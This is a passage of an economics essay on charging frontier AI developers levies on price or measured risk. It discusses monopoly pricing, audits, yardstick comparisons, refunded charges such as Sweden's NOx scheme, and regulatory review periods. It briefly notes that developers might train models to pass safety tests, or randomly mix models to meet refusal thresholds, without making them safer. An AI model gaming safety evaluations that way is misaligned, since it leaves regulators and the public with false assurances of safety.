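The threshold for harm per unit is 1/5 of the highest price anyone would pay if the regulator gives profit no weight, and 1/3 if it counts profit in full. If that price is $10 and costs are spread evenly from zero to $10, the thresholds are $2 and $3.33. A regulator with levies alone does as well as one that can also subsidise when harm is above the threshold. When harm is below it, the lowest-cost developers would still need a subsidy to charge what the regulator wants.

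At a posted price p, the levy is (3 − 2α)p − 1 + 2h, which is the schedule from the case with subsidies raised by 2h. It must rise by twice the harm because the developer cuts its own price by enough to cancel half of the increase. The table gives the results at the two thresholds, with the harm counted in welfare.

| | α = 0, h = 1/5 | α = 1, h = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | 3p − 3/5 | p − 1/3 |
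| Prices developers post | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Developers that leave | 60% | 33% |
| Expected welfare with no intervention | −0.008 | 0.042 |
| Expected welfare with the levy | 0.043 | 0.049 |

Some developers at the threshold would still sell too little if left alone. When α = 1 and h = 1/3, a developer with zero cost would charge 0.50, although 0.33 would cover both its cost and the harm. The levy lowers its price to 0.33 without any payment, by making higher prices unprofitable. A developer with a cost of 0.6 would sell too much if left alone. It would charge 0.80, and the levy raises its buyers' price to 0.93.

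The levy doesn't fully compensate outsiders for the harm they suffer. The zero-cost developer pays nothing at the threshold, though each unit it sells does harm worth 1/3. At α = 1, the expected revenue across all developers would cover only a third of outsiders' losses.

### A charge equal to the harm

The standard remedy for harm to outsiders, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, is a flat charge equal to the harm. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, notes that a regulator can do no better when every unit does the same harm and suppliers sell at cost. But a monopolist sells above cost, and Buchanan (1969), in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure*, pointed out that it already restricts its output, so charging it for the full harm can leave society worse off.

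In the original dollar example, the unit cost is $2. If each unit also does $3 of harm, a price of $5 would cover both, but the developer charges $6. A flat charge of $3 per unit would raise the buyer's price to $7.50 and cut sales from 4 million units to 2.5 million, when 5 million would be best.

Barnett (1980), in *The Pigouvian Tax Rule under Monopoly*, showed that the best charge on a monopolist is the harm minus an allowance for the worthwhile sales that its markup already prevents. If the harm in the example is $6, the best price is $8, and a charge of $4 produces it. If the harm is $3, the allowance is larger than the harm, so the best charge becomes a subsidy of $2.

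A flat charge equal to the harm can also lower expected welfare when the regulator doesn't know the developer's cost. In the linear example with α = 1 and h = 1/3, it lowers expected welfare from 0.042 to 0.037. The best flat charge is 1/9, a third of the harm, and it raises welfare to 0.044. Welfare reaches 0.049 under the levy that rises with the price, because that levy can be small for developers that sell too little and large for those that sell too much.

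### Whom the levy drives out

If all developers are equally dangerous, a regulator with α = 1 drives out the ones that should leave, because their costs are so high that cost and harm together exceed what any buyer would pay.

But a developer's cost may be evidence of danger. High costs could come from a large and capable model that needs heavy screening because it could do a lot of damage, or from an ordinary model whose developer screens with unusual care. Suppose the developer's unit cost is equally likely to be $2 or $4, and the regulator uses the heavier levy from the earlier comparison, $2 for each dollar above $3. The low-cost developer then sells 5 million units instead of 4 million, and the high-cost one sells 2 million instead of 3 million. The effect on outsiders depends on which of the two is more dangerous.

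| | Harm per unit at a cost of $2 | Harm per unit at a cost of $4 | Expected monthly harm, no levy | Expected monthly harm, with levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly developer is more careful | $5 | $1 | $11.5m | $13.5m |
| Costly developer is more dangerous | $1 | $5 | $9.5m | $7.5m |

No other schedule would solve the problem in the first row. The regulator would like the careful developer, whose costs are higher, to sell more than the careless one, but no schedule can make output rise with cost. In the linear example, this limit binds when each extra dollar of cost comes with a reduction in harm of more than 2 − α dollars. Using prices alone, the regulator can then do no better than to have careful and careless developers charge the same price.

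Kang models a regulator setting prices for consumers who differ in how much they want a product and in how much harm they do with each unit. The regulator knows the distribution of demand and the average harm per unit, but not how the two are correlated. It can use any price schedule, and it judges each one by its worst case.

If the regulator doesn't know how consumers' keenness relates to the harm they do per unit, or knows that the keenest consumers do the most harm per unit, the best policy is to cap how much each consumer may buy and leave purchases below the cap untaxed. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the largest consumers, so total harm depends only on the largest quantity the regulator allows. Taxing smaller consumers would deter useful purchases without reducing harm in that worst case. If the keenest consumers are known to do the least harm per unit, the best policy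 is a flat tax equal to the average harm.

Suppose that, at a price equal to cost, buyers' purchases would be spread evenly between zero and 10 units a month, and that each extra unit is worth a dollar less to a buyer than the one before. If the average harm is $1.80 a unit, Kang's condition sets the ceiling at 4 units, which constrains the 60% of buyers who would otherwise buy more. The flat tax would instead cut almost everyone's purchases by 1.8 units.

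In Kang's model, the regulator can't find out which consumers are harmful by asking them. The harm a consumer causes falls on other people, so it doesn't affect which terms the consumer prefers, and no schedule can separate harmful consumers from harmless ones with the same demand. Fixed safety costs did not affect the developer's price for much the same reason.

A low-cost developer resembles a keen consumer, since it gains most from each extra unit. By analogy, a regulator that suspects low-cost developers of being careless should limit sales, and one that is sure high-cost developers are more dangerous should use a flat charge. The analogy is loose because the suppliers Kang studies have no market power. The result applies more directly to an AI model's customers, where the limit would be a cap on each account's usage. A determined attacker could get round the cap by opening several accounts.

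### Charging for the risk itself

The regulator has to guess at the link between cost and danger because its levy depends on the price. It could charge for the danger instead. Suppose a unit does expected harm of e dollars without safeguards, and the developer can lower this by a dollars at a cost of θa²/2. The regulator charges t dollars for each dollar of expected harm that remains. On each unit, safety and the levy together cost the developer

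θa²/2 + t(e − a)

which is lowest when a = t/θ. At that point, another dollar of protection costs the developer exactly the t dollars it saves in levy.

The regulator needs to measure the remaining harm, but it doesn't need to ask for θ, hold any beliefs about it or pay a subsidy. If it also knows e, it can work out a, and then θ, which is t/a. So this levy reveals the cost of safety, which a levy on price mostly fails to do.

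If e is $3 and t is 1, a developer with a θ of 0.5 removes $2 of harm at a cost of $1 and pays a levy of $1. A developer with a θ of 1 removes $1 of harm at a cost of 50 cents and pays a levy of $2. The safer developer pays a smaller levy here, but under a levy on price it would pay more if its safeguards raised its price.

A levy on risk also gives developers a reason to spend on safety measures that they pay for only once per model. Suppose $6 million of research would remove $1 of harm from every unit. A developer that sells 4 million units a month would save $4 million a month in levy at t = 1, so it would recover the cost of the research in about six weeks.

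Buchanan's objection still applies to the rate. In the dollar example, a developer with a unit cost of $2 and a θ of 0.5 sells 4 million units a month without a levy and does $12 million of harm. Setting t = 1 cuts the harm to $3 million, but the price rises from $6 to $7 and sales fall to 3 million. The total gain to buyers, the developer and the treasury, net of harm, rises from $12 million to $13.5 million. At a rate of about 0.65, it would be slightly higher, at $13.8 million.

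The regulator could do better still by keeping t at 1 and exempting the first dollar of harm on each unit. This developer would still cut the harm to $1, but it would pay no levy and sell 3.5 million units. The total would reach $14.9 million. Like the progressive price cap, this levy exempts the developer up to a benchmark, but here the benchmark is a level of harm.

### Pollution control when costs are private

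Economists first worked through these problems for factory pollution. A fixed rate per dollar of harm is easy to set because every dollar of harm counts equally. But a pollution regulator usually measures tonnes, and each extra tonne may do more damage than the last. The right charge per tonne then depends on how much firms will emit, which depends on their private costs of cleaning up. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if, for example, it measured how often a model's safeguards fail and couldn't put a fixed value on each failure.

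In *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) combined tradable licences to pollute with a penalty for exceeding them and a subsidy for leaving them unused. If cleaning up turns out to be very expensive, firms pay the penalty instead. If it turns out to be cheap, the subsidy leads them to cut pollution below what their licences allow. The combination does at least as well as either licences or a charge alone.

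Kwerel (1977), in *To Tell the Truth*, asked whether firms would report their costs honestly to a regulator. Firms understate their costs when the reports will be used to set a charge, because they want a lower charge, but exaggerate them when the reports will determine how many licences are issued, because they want more licences. Kwerel combined the two instruments so that these incentives cancel and each firm does best by reporting truthfully if the others do.

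Both schemes pay firms for unused licences. A regulator that couldn't subsidise would have to drop these payments, and in Kwerel's scheme firms would then exaggerate their costs again. The regulator might be able to keep the payments if it first sold the licences for at least as much as it would later pay for unused ones, because it would then only be returning the firms' own money. Kwerel's result also assumes a competitive market in licences, which might not exist with only a handful of frontier developers.

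Baron (1985), in *Regulation of Prices and Pollution under Incomplete Information*, studied a single regulated firm whose pollution-control costs are private. As in the 1982 model, the regulator accepts some inefficiency to reduce the firm's information rent. Spulber (1988), in *Optimal Environmental Regulation under Asymmetric Information*, studied a whole industry in which the money for these rents has to come from the market itself. The regulator can reach the efficient, full-information outcome only if the gains from trade, minus the damage from pollution, are large enough to cover the firms' rents.

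The simple levy on risk avoids these rents because the regulator observes the harm that each developer's safeguards fail to prevent. The levy runs into problems when the regulator can't observe that harm.

### Measuring a rare catastrophe

A regulator can count common harms, such as fraud or bad advice, and estimate how much each developer's safeguards reduce them. Counting doesn't work for catastrophes, which are the main reason for regulating frontier developers separately.

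Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss of $1 trillion. Its expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million, and the developer should pay a tenth as much. After ten years, the more dangerous model would still have a 99% chance of having caused no such loss, and the safer one a 99.9% chance. Their records would probably look the same, so the regulator would have to set the levy using tests and expert judgement. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

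If the tests register only half of each real reduction in harm, the developer saves half as much in levies and sets a at t/(2θ). The regulator could correct for this by doubling the rate, but only if it knew how much the tests missed. The developer may also find it cheaper to train its model to pass the tests than to make it safe.

An insurance premium that varies with each developer's risk is close to the levy described above. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests that the government charge such premiums for disasters too large for private insurers, which he calls effectively a Pigouvian tax. But a regulator can't copy the rate from existing policies, because almost all of them exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a stake in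 the subject.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to regulate when the only evidence is a noisy test. The regulator charges every provider an entry fee, then limits what the provider may charge customers according to its model's test results. For example, a good result might let a provider earn $10 million and a bad one nothing. If a compliant model does well 90% of the time and a non-compliant one 30% of the time, their providers expect to earn $9 million and $3 million. Any fee between those figures keeps the compliant provider in the market and the other out. The regulator pays nothing, so the scheme satisfies the no-subsidy constraint.

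Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if no random mixture of non-compliant models counts as compliant. That condition easily fails when there are several requirements. Suppose a model must refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests about biology and at least 90% of those about hacking. One model refuses all the biology requests but only 85% of the hacking ones, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 92.5% of each kind and passes, though it has improved neither model. If the regulator tightens the rule to exclude every such mixture, it will also exclude some providers that comply.

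### Developers that cannot pay

The regulator could leave it to the courts to make developers pay for the harm they cause, instead of charging for risk in advance. But a developer can't pay more than it has. If a disaster costs $1 trillion and the developer's assets are worth $300 billion, it stands to lose only 30 cents for each dollar of harm. It would then choose a = 0.3/θ instead of a = 1/θ. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

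Trout's 2025 study assessed whether AI developers could pay damages of about $20 billion. He found it extremely likely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because after a disaster their investors might provide the money or might withdraw.

He concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay was not the main distortion in the industry. He gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfidence, and the small competitive advantage that research on rare disasters brings. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

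Some of his figures are out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but the company took in more than eight times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That growth makes the $20 billion test easier to pass, despite the company's operating loss.

The bigger limitation is that Trout chose $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not as an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. By his figures, American property and casualty insurers have a total surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it. His finding that the largest developers can pay doesn't extend to losses that large, because even Alphabet could cover only part of them.

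A levy on expected harm largely avoids this problem because the developer pays before any harm occurs. A developer with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss would owe $1 billion a year, which the largest developers could afford. At 1 in 100, it would owe $10 billion a year, and some developers would have to leave the market. A developer should leave if the expected harm exceeds the total value of its models to buyers. But it collects only part of that value, so a levy equal to the full expected harm could also drive out a developer whose models do more good than harm.

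### Audits and fines

A developer that pays a levy based on its measured risk has a reason to make that risk look small. In *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, Baron and Besanko (1984) extended the Baron-Myerson model by letting the regulator check a firm's costs afterwards and fine it. The best policy is to audit only firms that report high costs, since firms gain by exaggerating their costs, and to impose the largest permitted fine if the costs turn out to be low. By the same reasoning, a regulator that charges a levy on risk should concentrate its audits on developers that report low risk.

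Fines only take money from developers, so a regulator that can't subsidise can still use them. Suppose a developer sells 4 million units a month and understates the harm from each by $1. At t = 1, it saves $4 million a month. If an audit has a one in four chance of catching it, the fine has to be at least $16 million for each month of lying to deter this. Any large developer could pay that, so inability to pay matters much less for these fines than for damages after a catastrophe. The law may limit the fines more than developers' ability to pay does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. If a month of false reports counted as one violation, the developer would profit from lying even if it were certain to be caught.

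Audits of frontier developers are about to become more common in the United States. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadline covers six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It follows a September accord that Duball describes as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

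These audits differ from Baron and Besanko's in the ways that matter most for incentives. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that nobody has set the auditors a deadline. The developers also hire the auditors, whereas Baron and Besanko's auditor reports to a regulator that can impose a fine.

Illinois now requires yearly audits of the largest AI companies (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026), and California has set standards for independent audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). A regulator that wanted to charge for risk could build on both, but it would need auditors to estimate how much harm a model is likely to do, which is harder than checking whether its developer has followed the rules.

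Three bills in Congress would set up a federal system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest to be a draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies. Their tests could supply the measurements needed for a levy on risk, so regulators would not have to rely on auditors that developers choose. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but what developers can pay would limit that liability. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

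All of these plans need skilled auditors, and Irwin (2026) says in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that there are too few to staff a strong system. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on the AI sector could pay for oversight, and observe that governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI talent. A levy on risk could help fund the auditors it depends on, but the regulator would need many of them before it could start charging the levy.

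## Rival developers and changing costs

Wei and Zou's model assumes one seller, one period and a regulator that keeps its commitments, whereas the frontier AI market has several developers, costs that change within months, and lawmakers who keep revising the rules. Having several developers can help the regulator, because it can compare them.

### Judging developers by each other's costs

Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) proposed basing a regulated firm's price on the costs of identical firms. In the version Armstrong and Sappington describe, the regulator doesn't know in advance how far each firm's costs could fall, but it can later see those costs and what the firm spent on lowering them.

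Suppose three developers each serve a separate market like the one in the dollar example. Each has a unit cost of $4, which it could lower to $3 by spending $5 million a month. If the regulator sets each developer's price at its own cost, none of them will spend the money, because any saving would go to buyers. A yardstick regulator instead caps each developer's price at the average cost of the other two. A developer that cuts its cost then keeps the saving of $1 on each of 6 million units, so all three cut their costs and their caps fall to $3.

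At $3 the developers cover their unit costs but not the $5 million. The full scheme also pays each developer a subsidy equal to the average of what the others spent. A regulator that can't pay subsidies could instead add the rivals' spending to the cap. Buyers would then pay about $3.81, still less than $4, and the developers would break even.

The scheme goes wrong if the developers differ in ways the regulator can't see. Suppose their unit costs are $3, $4 and $5 for reasons they can't change. Their caps are then $4.50, $4 and $3.50. The third developer leaves, although its costs may be high because it screens more carefully. The second developer's cap then falls to $3, the cost of its only remaining rival, so it leaves too. The regulator now has no other developer to compare the first with. Shleifer's scheme can allow for differences that the regulator observes, much as Medicare pays hospitals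 according to the patient's diagnosis. An AI regulator would need to know how much of a cost difference comes from each of model size, safeguards and waste.

Yardsticks can also discourage developers from sharing what they learn. Suppose a developer's research lowers its own unit cost by $1. If publishing the research lowers its rivals' unit costs by 50 cents, the developer's cap also falls by 50 cents, and it keeps only half of its saving. Anthropic has published a good deal about how it made its classifiers cheaper, and a yardstick would have given it a reason to withhold that work.

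If the regulator can't observe costs even afterwards, it can compare the costs that developers claim. Suppose two developers in separate markets each have a unit cost of $2 or $4, with equal odds. They use similar chips, so their costs match 80% of the time. A developer that claims a cost of $2 must charge $2. One that claims $4 may charge $4.67, but pays a levy of $17.8 million a month if the other claims $2.

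A developer whose cost is $4 makes $3.6 million before the levy and pays the levy one time in five, so it breaks even on average. A developer whose cost is $2 but that claimed $4 would make $14.2 million before the levy and pay it four times in five, so it would also break even on average and gain nothing by lying. Buyers pay $2 or $4.67, compared with $3.17 or $6 under the levy on a single developer. The regulator never pays anyone, but Armstrong and Sappington describe a version with payments in both directions, under which the higher price could fall to cost.

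This depends heavily on how closely the costs move together. If they match only 60% of the time, the price for a developer claiming a cost of $4 must rise to $8, which is more than the $7 it would charge without regulation. Even at 80%, an honest high-cost developer sometimes owes $17.8 million for a month in which it made $3.6 million, and it might not be able to pay.

The developers can also defeat the scheme by both overstating their costs. If both have a cost of $2 and claim $4, neither pays the levy and each makes $14.2 million a month. They don't need an explicit agreement, because a developer that expects its rival to claim $4 does best to claim $4 itself. Armstrong and Sappington cite work by Tangerås showing that when firms can coordinate, yardsticks become almost worthless as the firms' costs become perfectly correlated. Similar costs therefore make the comparison more informative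 but also make collusion more damaging. A handful of frontier developers would also find it easier to coordinate than hundreds of hospitals.

### Returning the levy to the developers

With rivals in the market, a regulator can also reward a safe developer without public money. Suppose two developers sell 100 units each and pay a levy of $10 per unit of risk. The first creates 0.3 units of risk with each unit it sells and owes $300. The second creates 0.1 and owes $100. The regulator returns the $400 in proportion to output, so each developer gets $200. On net, the riskier developer pays $100 and the safer one receives $100.

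A single developer would only get its own money back. With two developers, the riskier one pays for the safer one's reward. A regulator with no money can therefore offer rewards, but this may not satisfy a law against subsidies, because the safer developer still receives more than it paid.

Sweden has run a refunded charge of this kind since 1992, on the nitrogen oxides that large boilers and power plants emit. Plants initially paid 40 kronor per kilogram, and the government returned the revenue, less a small administration fee, in proportion to the useful energy each plant produced. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2009) report in *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* that emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% within about three years and by half between 1992 and 2007. Total emissions stayed at roughly 15,000 tonnes a year, partly because the government extended the charge to smaller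 plants, while the regulated plants' energy output rose by 77%.

According to the Swedish environmental agency's annual results, *Kväveoxidavgiften* (Naturvårdsverket, 2025), nitrogen oxide emissions per unit of energy were about 57% lower in 2024 than when the charge began, but they have hardly improved since the 2010s. Plants owed 573 million kronor for 2024, and the agency returned about 561 million. Of the 415 production units, 113 were net recipients and 302 were net payers. At the current rate of 50 kronor per kilogram, a unit received more than it paid if it emitted less than about 0.17 kilograms per megawatt-hour.

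The charge probably caused a good part of the early fall, because although Sweden also had emission limits for individual plants, most plants went well below them. *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues, 2015) found that the refunded charge significantly increased adoption of equipment that cleans exhaust gases. France's charge, set at about 1% of the Swedish rate and without continuous monitoring, had no measured effect. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner argue that the refund made the high Swedish rate politically possible. Monitoring also helped in its own right, since about a third of the reductions up to 1996 came from adjusting combustion at little or no cost, but an AI regulator has no comparable way to measure risk.

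### Market shares and lobbying

A refund weakens the incentive to become safer, because a developer that lowers its risk also shrinks the fund from which it gets its refund. If the safer developer in the example removed its remaining risk, it would save $100 in levy, but the fund would also shrink by $100, and half of that would come out of its own refund. It would gain only $50. Fischer (2003), in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, shows that a levy at rate t affects a firm's choice of emissions as if the rate were

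t × (1 − the firm's share of output)

In Sweden, no owner has ever had more than 12% of output in a year, so even the largest effectively faced at least 88% of the charge. A developer with the 27% share that Zhang and colleagues give for a leading AI company would effectively face 73%. The charge would therefore give the developer with the most customers the weakest incentive to protect them.

The regulator could restore the full incentive by fixing the refund in advance, at $2 per unit sold in the example. But if both developers then reached a risk of 0.1, the regulator would collect $200 and owe $400. A tradable standard avoids this shortfall. The regulator sets an average level of risk, and developers above it buy credits from those below. The United States used such a system in the 1980s to phase lead out of petrol. A tradable standard needs a credit market that no single firm can influence,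 which would be hard to create with only a few frontier developers.

Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner point out that refunds also discourage firms from sharing improvements. If the safer developer taught its rival to reach a risk of 0.1, each would get back exactly what it paid, and the safer developer would lose its $100 reward. Under an ordinary levy, sharing would not change what it pays. The refund also needs a common measure of output. Useful energy worked well in Sweden, but tokens would not, because the riskier developer could split the same text into twice as many tokens, claim two-thirds of the refund and cut its net payment from $100 to $33.

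Refunds also change what developers lobby for. In the example, doubling the levy rate would double the safer developer's reward, so that developer would want a higher levy. Fredriksson and Sterner, in *The Political Economy of Refunded Emissions Payment Programs*, find that relatively clean firms may lobby for a higher charge, though less so if they doubt they will get the refund. Such support would be useful to a safety regulator, but the same developer would also lobby for a definition of risk that made its own models look good.

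Firms that pay more in levies than they get back in refunds may ask for the money to go elsewhere. *Green taxes* (Aidt, 2010) shows that polluters may lobby for refunds to go to voters instead of themselves, because this makes a lower tax cheaper to win. A regulator should not assume that every firm will support refunds to the industry.

### Where buyers go when the price rises

In Wei and Zou's model, a buyer who finds the developer too expensive buys nothing, but a real buyer can go to a rival or an open-weight model. The levy therefore costs buyers less. Someone who gained $3 from the frontier model and gains $2 from its replacement loses only $1. Driving out a high-cost developer also does less harm, since another can serve its customers. But the levy raises less revenue, and it may push buyers towards a more dangerous model.

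Suppose each unit of the frontier model does $1 of harm, and each unit of an open-weight model, whose users can remove its safeguards, does $3. If the levy reduces the frontier developer's sales by 10 units, it prevents $10 of harm from that model. Total harm rises if more than a third of the lost sales move to the open-weight model.

The evidence on how many buyers would switch is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Most buyers still chose closed models even though open-weight models of similar ability cost far less, so a levy that added a few per cent to a closed model's price would probably not have made them switch.

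Buyers switch quickly when a better model appears. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for around 60% of use, up from about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Much of the fall in the open-weight share came from the success of a new closed model, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. A levy might therefore reduce a developer's sales only a little while its model leads, but a great deal once a rival catches up. These figures are a year old and come from a marketplace designed to make switching easy. In data from Microsoft's Azure service, most companies that used several models still sent over 90% of their traffic to one.

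The regulator could extend the levy to the companies that host open-weight models. OpenRouter listed 90 hosts by December 2025, up from 27 a year earlier. Applying the levy to all of them would be difficult, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines makes no sale that could be taxed.

Sweden had a similar problem because monitoring was too expensive for small plants, so its charge applied only to the large plants they competed with. Refunding the money to the regulated plants mostly solved this, since the charge then hardly raised their costs on average. A refunded levy on AI developers would likewise limit how many buyers leave for models outside the scheme, though the riskiest developers would still lose some buyers.

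### Why a developer hides its low costs

With one period, the levy in the first example leads a low-cost developer to reveal its cost by posting a price of $3.17. Suppose instead that the regulator sets its terms one month at a time. If the developer posts $3.17, it makes $8 million in the first month, but the regulator then knows its cost is $2 and caps its price at $2, so the developer makes nothing in the second month. If it posts $4 and pays the levy, it also makes $8 million in the first month. The regulator then concludes that the developer's cost is high, drops the levy because there is nothing left to find out, and caps the price at $4. The developer makes $12 million in the second month.

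The low-cost developer would need to earn $20 million in the first month to be willing to reveal its cost, but even an unregulated monopolist with the same cost earns only $16 million. A heavier levy on the $4 price would make posing as a high-cost developer less attractive, but posing would still bring in $12 million in the second month. The low-cost developer can earn that much in the first month only by charging at least $4. At any price above $4, a high-cost developer would charge the same price and leave before the cap fell to $2. The levy can therefore separate the two types only if it stops the high-cost developer from selling anything in the first month.

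Economists call it the ratchet effect when a regulator tightens a firm's terms at each sign of low costs and never loosens them again. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole analysed it in 1985 for a regulator that offers linear contracts. Armstrong and Sappington explain that a regulator with subsidies can pay a low-cost firm in advance for the profit it will lose later, but a high-cost firm may then claim to be low-cost, take the payment and quit. A regulator that can only charge levies can't make this payment.

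The effect applies to safety as well as price. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner note that when regulators base emission standards on the best technology in use, a small group of firms may avoid adopting improvements to keep the standard from tightening. A few AI developers could hold back a better safeguard for the same reason.

The regulator solves only part of the problem by promising not to take a low-cost developer's profit. Once a developer has shown that its cost is $4, buyers would gain $2 million a month if the regulator dropped the levy, and the developer would lose nothing, so both sides would agree to drop it. But a low-cost developer that foresees this has more reason to pose as a high-cost one. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* observes that renegotiation is hard to ban when it benefits everyone involved. The regulator sometimes does better to let both types charge the same price at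 first, so that it does not learn a developer's cost and is not tempted to act on it.

### How long a schedule should last

Armstrong and Sappington show that a regulator that could commit permanently would repeat the best one-period policy for as long as costs stayed the same. But AI costs change. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for ability at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, or about 25% a month.

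Suppose the low-cost developer's unit cost falls from $2 to $1 while the benchmark stays at $3.17. The developer keeps charging $3.17, and its profit rises from $8 million to nearly $15 million a month. Buyers gain nothing, and lawmakers would face pressure to tighten the schedule. The schedule could also become too strict. A larger model with a unit cost of $5 could not be sold, because the regulator bans prices above $4.

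Developers have little reason to expect any levy schedule to last. New York finished revising its frontier AI law only in March 2026, and Congress may still add federal rules. A developer that reveals a low safety cost in 2027 can't know who will set its terms in 2029.

Under a fixed review period, the regulator promises only to keep the schedule until a set date and may then change it. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* reports that British regulatory contracts, which are unusually long, rarely last more than five to seven years.

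Rapid change helps here in one respect, because old information about costs soon loses its value. Suppose that what the regulator learns stays useful for only six months after each review. The low-cost developer then gives up six months of profit at $12 million by revealing itself, and the regulator can make up for this by raising the benchmark during the review period. With the $2 levy on the higher price, the calculation gives these results:

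| Time between reviews | Benchmark price |
|---|---|
| 18 months | $4.00 |
| 2 years | $3.76 |
| 5 years | $3.39 |
| No review | $3.17 |

If the review period were shorter than 18 months, the benchmark would have to exceed $4, and high-cost developers would use it too. So the review period must be at least three times as long as the information stays useful. A longer period allows a lower benchmark, but the changes that make the old information useless also make the old schedule wrong. A five-year period may suit a water company, but a schedule for AI would be badly out of date long before then.

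The regulator could instead commit to a rule that adjusts the terms automatically, as Sweden's refund does. The government kept the charge at 40 kronor per kilogram from 1992 until 2008, but as plants became cleaner, the refund fell from 9.64 kronor per megawatt-hour in 2000 to 8.02 in 2007. A plant's own improvement reduced its refund only in proportion to its share of output. For one of two equal developers that share would be half, so its own progress would still reduce its refund substantially.
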